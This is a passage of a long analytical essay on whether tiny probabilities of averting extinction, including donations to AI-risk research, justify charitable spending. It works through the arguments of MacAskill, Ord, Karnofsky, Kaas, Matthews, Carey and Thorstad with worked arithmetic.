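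MacAskill assumes that each of us should reason as if we were a random member of the whole population, past and future. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in a hundred million, and raising that to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of around 3. He doubts that informal arguments about AI or other dangers can provide a ratio millions of times larger.

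These priors are far less extreme than Yudkowsky's 10^−68, but MacAskill finds them harder to overcome because looking around a room can show that we are early humans without showing that early humans decide the future. We would see the same room if later generations were going to decide it.

MacAskill does think that living early in history makes it more likely that we are unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone and one person's resources are an unusually large share of the total. Economic growth is also abnormally fast. If it continued at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid progress makes it more likely that people will soon invent whatever technology determines the future. In 2019 he used these considerations to estimate a probability of between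 0.1% and 1% that this is the most influential time, though he called the range "very made-up".

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that the conclusion depended mostly on the low prior. He argued that extinction and a permanent takeover by one set of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one and the prior should favour early centuries. Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that an event will happen in the next period if it has not happened in the previous n. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives about 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord preferred to measure history in lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figure to about 5%, or 2.5% with a different version of the rule. Modest evidence could then take it above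 10%.

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give a 50% probability to being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of successors. The result also depends on whether we start counting from the first humans, the first farms or the first computers. Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit strength, where one person's record doesn't prevent a later one. But he objected that MacAskill's prior seems to imply almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century. He also conceded that priors alone can't settle the argument if we know only that the prior should decline over time, and not how fast.

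MacAskill's prior suits a donor who is choosing between spending and saving, while Ord's is more relevant to one who wants to know whether the danger is real. MacAskill did not present his prior as a reason to dismiss work on existential risk. He wrote that even a 0.1% probability of living at the most influential time might justify putting significant resources into the activities that would be best at such a time.

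Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a further problem. MacAskill's claim includes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future, but many people think the present is critical because humanity might not survive it. If N million people are alive now or still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 10% × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

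Most of this probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out, so that few later people could be more influential. Mogensen's correction therefore shows that a low prior can't rule out that the present is dangerous, but it gives no reason to think anyone can remove the danger.

MacAskill has since moved towards the opposite view. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he revisited his earlier scepticism and said we are entering one of the most critical periods in history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Evidence about AI could overcome his own low prior, at least.

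### Claims on a finite future

The EA Forum's *Pascal's Mugging* says that the mugging does not appear to affect the value of high-stakes causes. This is roughly right when the stakes are the people now alive. For 8 billion people, Hanson's limit of 100/X is about 1 in 80 million, and only about 26 bits of evidence would bring that to even odds. An organisation that claims to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion also isn't claiming to control the fates of 8 billion people, so the penalty gives no reason to call its claim absurd.

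The penalty is a serious problem for a supporter who answers every doubt by pointing to 10^52 future lives. Each added zero lowers the prior probability of being able to affect so many, so the supporter needs evidence that those lives will be possible and that they depend on what people do now. Evidence that we live early in human history may provide part of this, if the doomsday and simulation arguments don't undermine it. Until the supporter has dealt with both arguments, citing a larger number of lives strengthens the case much less than it seems to.

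But a critic can't use the penalty to give MIRI a probability of 10^−50. Most of the improbability comes from humanity's position in history, and a critic who grants that this generation could lose the whole future has already accepted that position. Applying that part of the penalty to the organisation would count the same doubt twice. The remaining improbability is that of being one of the few people alive today who matter to the outcome. If 10,000 people work seriously on a problem, a randomly chosen person has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of being one of them, but the staff of a research organisation already know that they are. They still need evidence that their work can reduce the danger.

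## Pulling a rough estimate back towards the typical charity

The leverage penalty is based on counting how few people can affect a great many others. In 2011 Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion from experience with charities. Extremely effective charities are rare and rough calculations are often wrong, so a rough calculation that shows an enormous benefit is usually mistaken. His remedy, the Bayesian adjustment, combines the estimate with a prior for how much good charities do.

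Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) argues against donors who multiply several guesses together and use the result as it stands. They admit the result is rough but defend it as unbiased, meaning that it seems as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought this led to absurd choices. Suppose someone can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and also has a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If the guess is taken at face value, they should let the child drown and give the $1,000 to research instead.

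Toby Ord explained in the comments why an unbiased measurement still needs correcting. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, the best prediction for their next test is below 150. The average is 100 and very few people have an IQ as high as 150, so luck probably raised the first score.

Karnofsky's example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by readers' reviews. It gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. Three real reviews of 5 would earn a beer a score of only 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would earn 4.70. The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

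Choosing a prior is harder for charities because nobody knows the average, or which charities to average over. A donor could compare MIRI with all charities, with research institutes, or with groups that hope to prevent extinction, and each comparison would give a different prior. Karnofsky thought people usually do better relying on an intuitive sense of what charities achieve than writing the prior down. He offered the mathematics as an illustration, and had more confidence in his intuitions than in the model.

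### The normal case

Dario Amodei worked out the formula for GiveWell. Let v be the true value of a donation, on a scale where the average charity is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve), the prior probability of v is proportional to exp(−v²/2). If the estimate X has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the probability of getting X when the true value is v is proportional to exp(−(X − v)²/2s²).

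Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product is another bell curve. It peaks where v² + (X − v)²/s² is smallest, which is where v = (X − v)/s². Solving for v gives the adjusted estimate:

v = X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 falls only to 9.9. With an error of 1 it falls to 5, and with an error of 10 it falls to about 0.1.

Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, and set s equal to X. The adjusted value becomes X/(1 + X²), which is close to 1/X when X is large. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he added the case of several independent, equally rough estimates that all agree. The average of K such estimates has an error of X/√K, so the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/K).

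| Estimate X | Adjusted value, one rough estimate | Adjusted value, 100 independent rough estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | about 0.1 |

With a single estimate, the adjusted value never exceeds 0.5, and it falls as X rises above 1. By contrast, a donor who assumes that the estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values the action at 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit as X does. Karnofsky argued that such a fixed discount looks very cautious but is far too small for extravagant claims.

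The decline comes from the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. Ord doubted that the error should grow so fast, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With X/2 the adjusted value still falls eventually, but with the square root it becomes X/(1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky defended proportional growth by arguing that it keeps the chance that the true value is zero or less at a constant 16%. This seems reasonable for back-of-the-envelope calculations, where a larger answer doesn't indicate a better method.

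The last column shows why Karnofsky preferred to examine a charity from many angles. For this to work, the estimates have to be independent, and he warned that formal estimates of the same charity seldom are, because they tend to share data and assumptions. They also have to cover the whole claim, because a hundred good arguments that AI is dangerous would leave the other three factors in MIRI's efficacy as uncertain as before.

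### The metawidget example

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, which Steven Kaas wrote in 2013 with funding from MIRI, first restates Karnofsky's point without bell curves. In its hypothetical example, a donor is considering giving to a centre for inventing "metawidgets". There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets are impossible and the donation achieves nothing. There is a 50% chance that they have a modest use, such as repairing printers, worth 1 unit. There is a 0.01% chance that they do something extraordinary, such as curing lung cancer, worth 100 units. The modest outcome contributes 0.5 units to the expected value, 50 times the 0.01 units contributed by the extraordinary one.

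The donor then commissions an analysis, which reports a value of 100. Such analyses give the right answer half the time, and otherwise give one of the three answers at random. The chance of this report is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 if metawidgets are extraordinary, and 1/6 if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and the ratio between the two contributions falls from 50:1 to 50:4. This raises the expected value of the donation only from 0.51 to about 0.54.

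Two more independent analyses with the same result would reverse the order, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A cure for cancer would still be only about 0.6% likely, but it would now account for more than half of the donation's expected value. So a donor who makes this adjustment can still act on an unlikely outcome if the evidence for it is good enough.

The example also depends on how much the extraordinary outcome is worth. If it were worth 100,000 units with the same prior probability, it would contribute 10 units to the expected value before any analysis, and the modest outcome would hardly matter. Karnofsky's conclusion needs a prior that falls quickly enough as value rises to prevent this, and Kaas's main objection is that such priors are too extreme to be credible.

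He also objects that donors might apply the same prior twice. Suppose an analyst starts with a raw estimate of 4 and an error of 1, applies Karnofsky's formula and reports 2. A donor who mistakes the 2 for a raw estimate and applies the formula again gets 1. The same thing happens if a charity has already allowed for the usual failure rate of research projects and a donor then marks down the result for the same reason. Karnofsky answered that he had never recommended making both adjustments. That resolves the objection in principle, but a donor still has to find out which doubts an estimate already accounts for.

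### What a normal prior rules out

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, Yudkowsky objected to Karnofsky's charted example, in which X is 10 and the error is 1. He pointed out that the curves for the prior and the estimate hardly overlap. On these assumptions, an estimate as high as 10 should turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Anyone who gets one should suspect the prior or the stated error, instead of settling on 5, which both curves make very unlikely. The objection is weaker when the error is 10, because an estimate for an average charity could then easily come out that high.

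Carl Shulman, commenting on GiveWell's second post, argued that the normal prior was wrong. A normal distribution puts about one charity in 30,000 more than four standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one in 700 billion more than seven above. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Even in hindsight, someone who held a normal prior could not believe that the smallpox vaccine or the crop research behind the Green Revolution had done so much more good than an ordinary project, because they would always find a hoax or a mistake more likely.

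He then turned the prior into a "charity doomsday argument":

1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, some charitable projects are immensely cost-effective, such as the successful search for dangerous asteroids.
2. According to the prior, it is overwhelmingly likely that no project is immensely cost-effective.
3. Therefore humanity is almost certainly heading for early extinction, stagnation or some other cramped future.

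Shulman found it implausible that we could learn this from intuitions about charities alone. The argument is a reductio meant to discredit the second premise.

Kaas illustrates the first premise with rough figures for asteroid surveys. If an asteroid large enough to cause extinction arrives every hundred million years, the risk in any century is one in a million. Surveys costing about $100 million ruled out such an impact in the near future. By his estimate, they cost roughly $10,000 for each present life saved in expectation, compared with $1,000 for good international aid, so a donor who counts only present lives should prefer the aid. But if Bostrom's 10^52 future lives are included, the surveys saved 10^38 lives per dollar in expectation. The doomsday argument therefore works only if future people count.

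Karnofsky accepted that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved, and thought a log-normal prior more defensible. Under a log-normal prior, the logarithm of a charity's value follows a bell curve, so a charity is as likely to be ten times better than the typical one as ten times worse. He suggested repeating the calculation with logarithms. But Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on GiveWell's first post, pointed out that a few very large values pull up the mean of such a distribution. If the logarithm of the value has mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected value is exp(m + σ²/2), not exp(m).

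This adjustment can change the result. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 10 in the prior and a factor of 100 in the error of the estimate. A charity that claims to be a million times as good as the typical one then has an expected value of about 130 times the typical charity's. One that claims to be a trillion times as good has an expected value of about 2,100 times the typical charity's. The adjustment removes nearly all of the claimed advantage in both cases, but the charity with the larger claim still has the higher expected value.

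A bold estimate would count for less after adjustment if bolder claims were also likely to be wrong by a larger factor. Karnofsky reported that redoing his analysis with the correct formula hardly changed the results, which is what happens if the error grows in this way. Even then, the expected value of a charity with a very bold claim only falls back to that of the average charity.

The doomsday argument is a problem for the log-normal prior too. With the same prior, a project 10^40 times as good as the typical one is 40 standard deviations above it and has a probability below 10^−300. Shulman pointed out that someone with such a prior could watch spacecraft settle the galaxy and still not believe it, much as Yudkowsky's Muggle rejects the equations for dark energy.

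### When larger claims start behind

Karnofsky did not think his conclusion depended on either curve. He wrote that the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X "falls faster than X rises".

The prior expected value at stake in claims of an impact of size X depends on X multiplied by the probability of an impact that large. If making a claim 100 times larger makes it more than 100 times less probable, this product shrinks, and the larger claim has a lower prior expected value. If the claim becomes less than 100 times less probable, the product grows, and it grows again for a still larger claim. The biggest claims then dominate every decision before there is any evidence, as in Pascal's mugging. The leverage penalty is the borderline case, in which claims of every size have the same prior expected value and their ranking depends on the evidence.

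Kaas tested a prior that meets Karnofsky's condition. It assumes that the number of lives a charity saves with a million dollars follows a Pareto distribution, a curve often used for incomes, with a minimum of 10 and an exponent of 1.5. The probability that a charity saves more than X lives is then (10/X)^1.5. An aid charity's claim to save more than 1,000 lives has a prior probability of 10^−3, and an existential risk charity's claim to save more than 100,000 has one of 10^−6. The second claim is 100 times as large but 1,000 times less probable, so before any evidence is considered, its size multiplied by its probability is a tenth of the first claim's.

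The aid charity needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds, and the existential risk charity needs a ratio of about a million. But a donor comparing the two can accept lower odds for the second, because a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives is worth as much as saving 1,000 for certain. A likelihood ratio of about 10,000 would raise that charity's prior to 1%.

Kaas thought this was achievable. Out of a million charities, most are obviously not trying to do anything on such a scale, so knowing a charity's general purpose already rules out most of its competitors. The donor also only needs to narrow the field to about a hundred, not find the one charity in a million. People overcome far worse odds when they recognise a friend in a foreign country. The prior odds against it being that person may be billions to one, but a good look at their face is enough.

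Unlike in the comparison with the friend, the donor has no decisive evidence. MacAskill put the likelihood ratio of a barely significant randomised trial at around 3, so it would take seven independent trials to bring the aid charity to even odds, and nine to bring the existential risk charity to 1%. An aid charity can run those trials, but nobody can run a trial of preventing extinction, so the existential risk charity's factor of 10,000 has to come from arguments and indirect signs of progress. The charity's purpose supplies some of that factor, since a charity with an unrelated purpose, such as a donkey sanctuary, will not prevent extinction, but stating the right purpose does not show that a charity can achieve it.

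Karnofsky thought experience pointed the other way. He wrote that back-of-the-envelope calculations could have predicted enormous value for a great many projects, few of which had worked out. Kaas replied that a handful of failures is weak evidence against claims of only a modest chance of success. If ten projects each had a 10% chance of an enormous success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time. Forty failures out of forty would be stronger evidence, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the claims were right. Neither Karnofsky nor Kaas counted how many such projects had failed.

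Kaas also tried treating an estimate as either entirely right or worthless. He used an estimate from a talk by Anna Salamon that research on AI risk would save the lives of eight people alive today per dollar. If aid saves a life for $1,000, a donor who counts only people alive today should prefer aid only if Salamon's estimate has less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. Kaas thought this much doubt was extreme. He guessed that the estimate was too high, but not by a factor of 10,000.

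An estimate of this kind is the product of several guesses, so if four of them are each ten times too high, the estimate is 10,000 times too high. Kaas himself expected organisations to overestimate their own effectiveness. So even counting only people alive today, the comparison is closer than the headline figure of eight lives per dollar suggests.

The shape of the prior matters much more for future lives. Under the same Pareto distribution, if one claim is 10^40 times as large as another, its size multiplied by its prior probability is 10^20 times smaller. With an exponent of 1.1, it would be only 10^4 times smaller. Nobody has measured charities anywhere near that range, so a donor can't learn which exponent is right from experience with real charities.

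### Ordinary aid has long-run effects too

Replying in the comments on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* in 2013, Karnofsky denied that his prior made any particular event extremely improbable. He said the prior was about how good an action is relative to the alternatives, not how many lives it would save. A donor who compares a 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives with an even chance of saving one may have overestimated the first action, but may also have underestimated the second.

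Nick Beckstead's reply in the same discussion partly answers Shulman's examples from history. A share's thousandfold rise doesn't show that investors could have known it was cheap. Likewise, a project that turned out to be a triumph need not have had an enormous expected value when it began. But donors can identify cheap vaccination in advance, because researchers have measured its effects. The reply therefore works for a prior with a fairly thin tail, but not for a normal distribution.

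Karnofsky also thought that people who rely on tiny probabilities of vast benefits neglect "flow-through effects". Saving one person's life can lead to help for others, and may have a small chance of an enormous effect. If the far future depends on everything people do now, aid could affect those 10^52 lives too. The doomsday argument is then much weaker, because a vast future for humanity need not make any one charity immensely better than the rest.

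Kaas had tried to measure one such effect, which is that saving lives may speed up economic growth and so bring forward the settlement of space. He supposed that a country of 100 million people changes the date by one month, or less than a billionth of a year per person. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that each year of delay loses about one reachable galaxy in several billion. Saving one life would then be worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^19. If aid had no other long-run effect, even a very unpromising attempt to prevent extinction would be better.

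But aid might also affect the risk of extinction. Suppose a research project lowers that risk by one in a billion for every million dollars. The same money spent on aid would save about 1,000 lives, so aid would lower the risk as much as the project does if each life saved lowered it by one in a trillion. Saving 100 million people would then lower it by 1 in 10,000. That isn't obviously absurd, given how much a richer and more stable world might matter, but there is little evidence for it. The effect could also be harmful, since economic growth might speed up dangerous technologies more than it helps societies handle them. Kaas argued that it would be a major coincidence if the best way to save lives in poor countries were also the best way to make humanity safe.

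The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because multiplying both sides by 10^52 leaves their ratio unchanged. A supporter of MIRI therefore has to argue that its research lowers the risk more per dollar than aid does. A focused project might well do so if few other people are working on the problem. Kaas guessed that this was the case, but called his argument vague and sketchy.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) restated the adjustment without a normal prior. He argued that feeling too unsure to call a claim extremely improbable is no reason to conclude that a gift is overwhelmingly valuable, an objection Thorstad later made to the nontrivial probability gambit. Karnofsky proposed treating a rough calculation as one model among several, each with a range of values it might give after correction. If the rough calculation's range is so wide that almost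 any value fits, it gives the donor almost no information, and the conclusion depends on the other models. One of these might be the observation that giving money to strangers who make large promises seldom works out well.

This captures Karnofsky's earlier distinction between a small probability that is well founded and one that is only a guess. But he later added a note that the calculations used medians, because priors with very heavy tails gave unrealistically high means. He believed the same points held for means, but had not constructed a satisfactory example. That leaves a gap, because expected value is a mean and the dispute is over whether rare, enormous outcomes should dominate it.

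Kaas and Karnofsky disagreed less than the title of Kaas's essay suggests. Karnofsky wrote that he agreed with the title and always had. He thought the adjustment defeats the case for an existential risk charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong argument for its own impact. Kaas also rejected that kind of appeal, and said that donors had to investigate each charity's effectiveness. Karnofsky accepted that someone who had studied the issues and got to know the people involved could be justified in backing a project with a very small estimated chance of success. They still disagreed about how strong the case had to be, and probably about whether MIRI had made it.

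## Setting efficacy so low that it cancels the stakes

Karnofsky and Kaas disagreed about how much to discount an estimate of MIRI's value, but Matthews doubted that such an estimate existed. Supporters at a conference had told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk matters more than global poverty. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), written for Vox, he replied that nobody knows how small the chance is, and that whether the supporters are right depends entirely on its size.

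His argument starts from Bostrom's figure of 10^54 years of future human life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. Bostrom wrote that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Bostrom's inputs multiply to 10^30 lives, ten billion times the result he states, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

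In a passage quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Matthews then imagines a $1,000 gift to MIRI. If the gift lowers the probability of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, and 10^52 lives are at stake, it saves 10^35 lives in expectation, and the donation is brilliant. If it lowers the probability by only 10^-65, it saves 10^-13 lives, which is "pretty miserable". Matthews has no faith that anyone understands the risk well enough to distinguish between these two probabilities, and he thinks the case for giving depends on doing so.

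He added a version of Pascal's mugging in which a wizard asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent extinction. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints it.

### What a figure like 10^-65 implies

Alexander replied by asking what believing the smaller figure would imply. He read it as 10^-66, though Matthews's multiplication gives 10^-65. He describes a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him out of the laboratory. A meteorite hits him in mid-air and knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his face, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the 2016 election and that he has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplies rough probabilities for these events and gets 10^-65. By that estimate, anyone who gives the donation a 10^-66 chance of working must think this story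 is ten times as likely as the donation working. At Matthews's figure, the two are equally likely.

Alexander's rule that "nothing is ever 10^-66" is too strong, because any particular long sequence of coin flips can be that unlikely. But a donation could help in many ways, such as through a useful theorem, a new recruit or a warning that reaches the right official. A critic who puts the chance that it helps at 10^-65 has to be almost perfectly sure that it won't help in any of these ways.

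Without such certainty, a critic can arrive at a tiny efficacy only if the donation is about as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it. Matthews also raised this possibility, because he thought the obvious way to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. Ryan Carey replied in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) that people were also lobbying politicians, forecasting the technology and trying to speed up safety work relative to other AI research, and that it would be odd if all of these increased the risk. Carey's reply makes an exact balance implausible. The donation could still do net harm, but its efficacy would then be negative rather than tiny.

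### Why not knowing doesn't make the figure small

A donor who is unsure whether 10^-17 or 10^-65 is right should average the two figures, weighted by their probabilities. With even odds, the average is about 5 × 10^-18, and the gift still saves 5 × 10^34 lives in expectation. That falls to a single life only if the donor gives 10^-17 a probability of about 10^-35. Matthews could reply that he claimed only that nobody could rule out 10^-65, but for his objection to work, he would need to be extremely confident that 10^-17 is wrong.

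Carey made the same complaint without the arithmetic. He counted four doubts in Matthews's article: whether human-level AI is possible, whether intelligence would give a machine power over people, whether AI might remain a mere tool, and what "friendly" could mean for a machine. Carey thought these were reasons to be unsure, and that someone unsure of a proposition should give it a probability nearer 50% than 10^-50. Even if all four questions had to be settled in MIRI's favour, and each had an independent 50% chance, the estimate would fall only by a factor of 16. However, none of the four doubts concerns how much $1,000 can achieve.

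Carey borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference. A volunteer on a US presidential campaign has somewhere between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, and nobody dismisses volunteering as Pascal's mugging. Carey thought it would take a great deal of argument to show that every proposal for reducing AI risk had a much lower chance than that. However, Wiblin could estimate the odds from vote totals and the number of active campaigners, and there is no comparable record of averted extinctions.

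A commenter who had been at the same conference defended Matthews. The commenter took Matthews to mean that researchers have about as much evidence for a 10^-15 chance of saving the future as for any other tiny positive chance, so a donor should spread their belief over the whole range, and nobody knows where the range ends. Carey replied that a distribution over probabilities reduces to a single probability, which should be estimated from the record of other attempts to make technology safer.

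If belief is spread equally over every power of ten from 10^-15 down to 10^-50, the average is about 3 × 10^-17. Extending the range down to 10^-500 lowers the average only to about 2 × 10^-18. The bottom of the range has little effect on the average, so the commenter was wrong to think that the difficulty of finding it helps Matthews. But the average depends almost entirely on the top. If the range began at 10^-30 instead, the average would be about 10^15 times smaller. The commenter was right about the top, because neither Matthews nor the supporters he met had given a reason to start at 10^-15, and averaging can't supply one.

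### The break-even efficacy

A donor can avoid some of this by first working out what the same money would achieve elsewhere. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates that saving a life costs between $3,500 and $5,500 through the four programmes it recommends. At $5,000 a life, $1,000 saves 0.2 lives. The same gift to MIRI does as well if its efficacy multiplied by the number of lives at stake is also 0.2.

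The table gives that efficacy for three counts of the lives at stake. The middle count is an estimate that Bostrom called conservative, based on a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. The last column assumes that every $1,000 achieves as much as the first $1,000.

| Lives at stake | Efficacy needed from $1,000 | Cut in risk needed from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 2.5 × 10^-11 | 0.0025 percentage points |
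| 10^16 (a billion people for a billion years) | 2 × 10^-17 | 2 × 10^-9 percentage points |
| 10^52 (settling space, with minds in computers) | 2 × 10^-53 | 2 × 10^-45 percentage points |

At Matthews's larger figure of 10^-17, the donation is brilliant only in the last row, where 10^52 lives are at stake. With 10^16 lives at stake, it saves 0.1 lives, half as many as the aid charity would. If only present lives count, the aid charity saves 2.5 million times as many. A critic who rejects the 10^52 can therefore defend giving to aid instead without assuming a probability anywhere near as low as 10^-65.

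In the first row the required figure is small but not absurd, and people have made estimates close to it. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the EA Forum, considers a proposed fund that would aim to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for between $100 million and $1 billion. If it succeeded, it would save a present life for $125 to $1,250, which is 4 to 40 times better than break-even. The post also estimates a cost of $375 a life for work on AI, assuming that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk. The first estimate relies on a target and the second on a guess, rather than on measurements. Alexander had argued elsewhere that anyone with $30 million could probably do much better than lower the risk by one in a million, which is roughly the break-even rate. The post replied that this wasn't obvious. One commenter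 expected further donations to achieve perhaps 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars spent on such risks, which could eliminate the advantage over break-even.

Other choices also change the break-even efficacy. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that people now alive have about 32.5 years left on average. If an aid charity saves a child who then lives another 60 years, counting years instead of lives roughly doubles the efficacy that MIRI needs. But Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* uses the roughly $10 million that US policymakers put on a life. A government that applied this value to everyone alive could justify spending the $1,000 at an efficacy 2,000 times lower than the donor needs.

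Alexander defends rough numbers with an example from 80,000 Hours. A typical doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life a year by treating patients, while giving away a tenth of a doctor's salary could add 300. Even if the estimate for treating patients were 50 times too low, the donations would still add more. MIRI's case has far more room for error if 10^52 lives are at stake, but if the figure is 8 billion, a 50-fold error would reverse even the most favourable estimate for the proposed fund.

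### Inflated stakes

The number of future lives deserves the same scrutiny as efficacy. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the usual estimates are too high by many orders of magnitude. The final version appeared in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

Bostrom's conservative estimate shows how the corrections work. He multiplied 10^16 future lives over a billion years by a cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, and got 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this treats the cut in risk as a chance of surviving the whole billion years. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries, and even a 10^-8 chance of doing so requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century. A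 tiny cut in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous cut in the risk per century, and people alive now have little control over most of those centuries.

Background risk, the danger that a project leaves in place, lowers the stakes further. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 more centuries, or 4 billion future lives at a billion lives a century, instead of 10^16. Getting safely through the present century would be worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 centuries, or 5 billion lives. The break-even efficacy for a $1,000 gift is then 4 × 10^-11, slightly higher than if we count only people alive now.

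A higher risk makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, contrary to a common assumption. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad compared preventing a catastrophe to a gruelling treatment with even odds of success. He would accept the treatment at 34, with a long life ahead of him, but perhaps not at 95.

Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population. Bostrom and others multiply the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might spend there. This was reasonable when food limited population, but people in rich countries now have fewer children than they could support, and usually too few to replace themselves. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Fertility might recover, and a population of digital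 minds needn't follow human trends, so this evidence gives more reason to doubt that population will reach the maximum than to expect that it will dwindle.

### Estimating risk and stakes together

Thorstad's point about background risk also shows an error in how people combine their guesses. He examines a model of biosecurity spending that estimates the number of biological catastrophes per century separately from the number of future life-years each would destroy. But the two "must be modeled together", because a riskier future contains fewer expected lives.

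Suppose a donor thinks two futures equally likely, each with a billion lives a century. In one the risk stays at 20% per century, so 5 billion lives depend on surviving this century. In the other it stays at one in ten million, so 10^16 lives do. A gift removes a billionth of this century's risk, whatever that risk is. A donor who averages the risks and the stakes separately gets a risk of about 10% and stakes of 5 × 10^15 lives, and concludes that the gift saves 500,000 lives. Working through each future gives a different answer:

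- in the risky future, 10^-9 × 0.2 × 5 × 10^9 = 1 life;
- in the safe future, 10^-9 × 10^-7 × 10^16 = 1 life.

The gift saves one life either way. The other 499,999 came from combining the danger of one future with the size of the other.

A future can have both features only if the risk is high now and soon becomes very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell from 20% this century to one in ten million afterwards, the same gift would save 2 million lives. A donor who gave this future a 1% probability would still expect to save 20,000 lives.

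*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* relies on this possibility. It supposes a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Together these reduce the stakes by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if they start at 10^52. A commenter replied that the case for reducing risk then depends on an extra claim, that people who handle a dangerous technology well can use it to remove nearly all other risks. That claim needs evidence, and Thorstad has separately criticised supporters who assign such claims a modest probability without evidence.

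The same post also argues that 10^52 is far too low, because there is some chance of infinitely many happy minds. This reasoning has the same defect as Pascal's wager. As another commenter pointed out, it makes every action infinitely valuable, since the chance exists whatever anyone does.

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that audiences tend to answer each of his corrections by saying their estimate of the stakes can lose that many zeros and still be large enough. He replies that it may not be large enough after all the corrections together. Whether it is depends on the initial estimate. With an efficacy of 10^-12, stakes of 10^16 lives are worth 10,000 lives, and background risk alone can remove more than those four zeros. Stakes of 10^52 lives leave 40 zeros, but most of those depend on settling other star systems and running minds on computers.

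### When a tiny number is an argument

Very small numbers can be legitimate in this debate. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting another 100,000 years, about as long as light takes to cross the galaxy, would be 0.8^1000, or roughly 10^-97. That is far smaller than anything Matthews proposed, and small enough to cancel 10^52 lives. It also follows from a stated assumption, so anyone who thinks the risk will probably fall can challenge that assumption and recalculate the figure.

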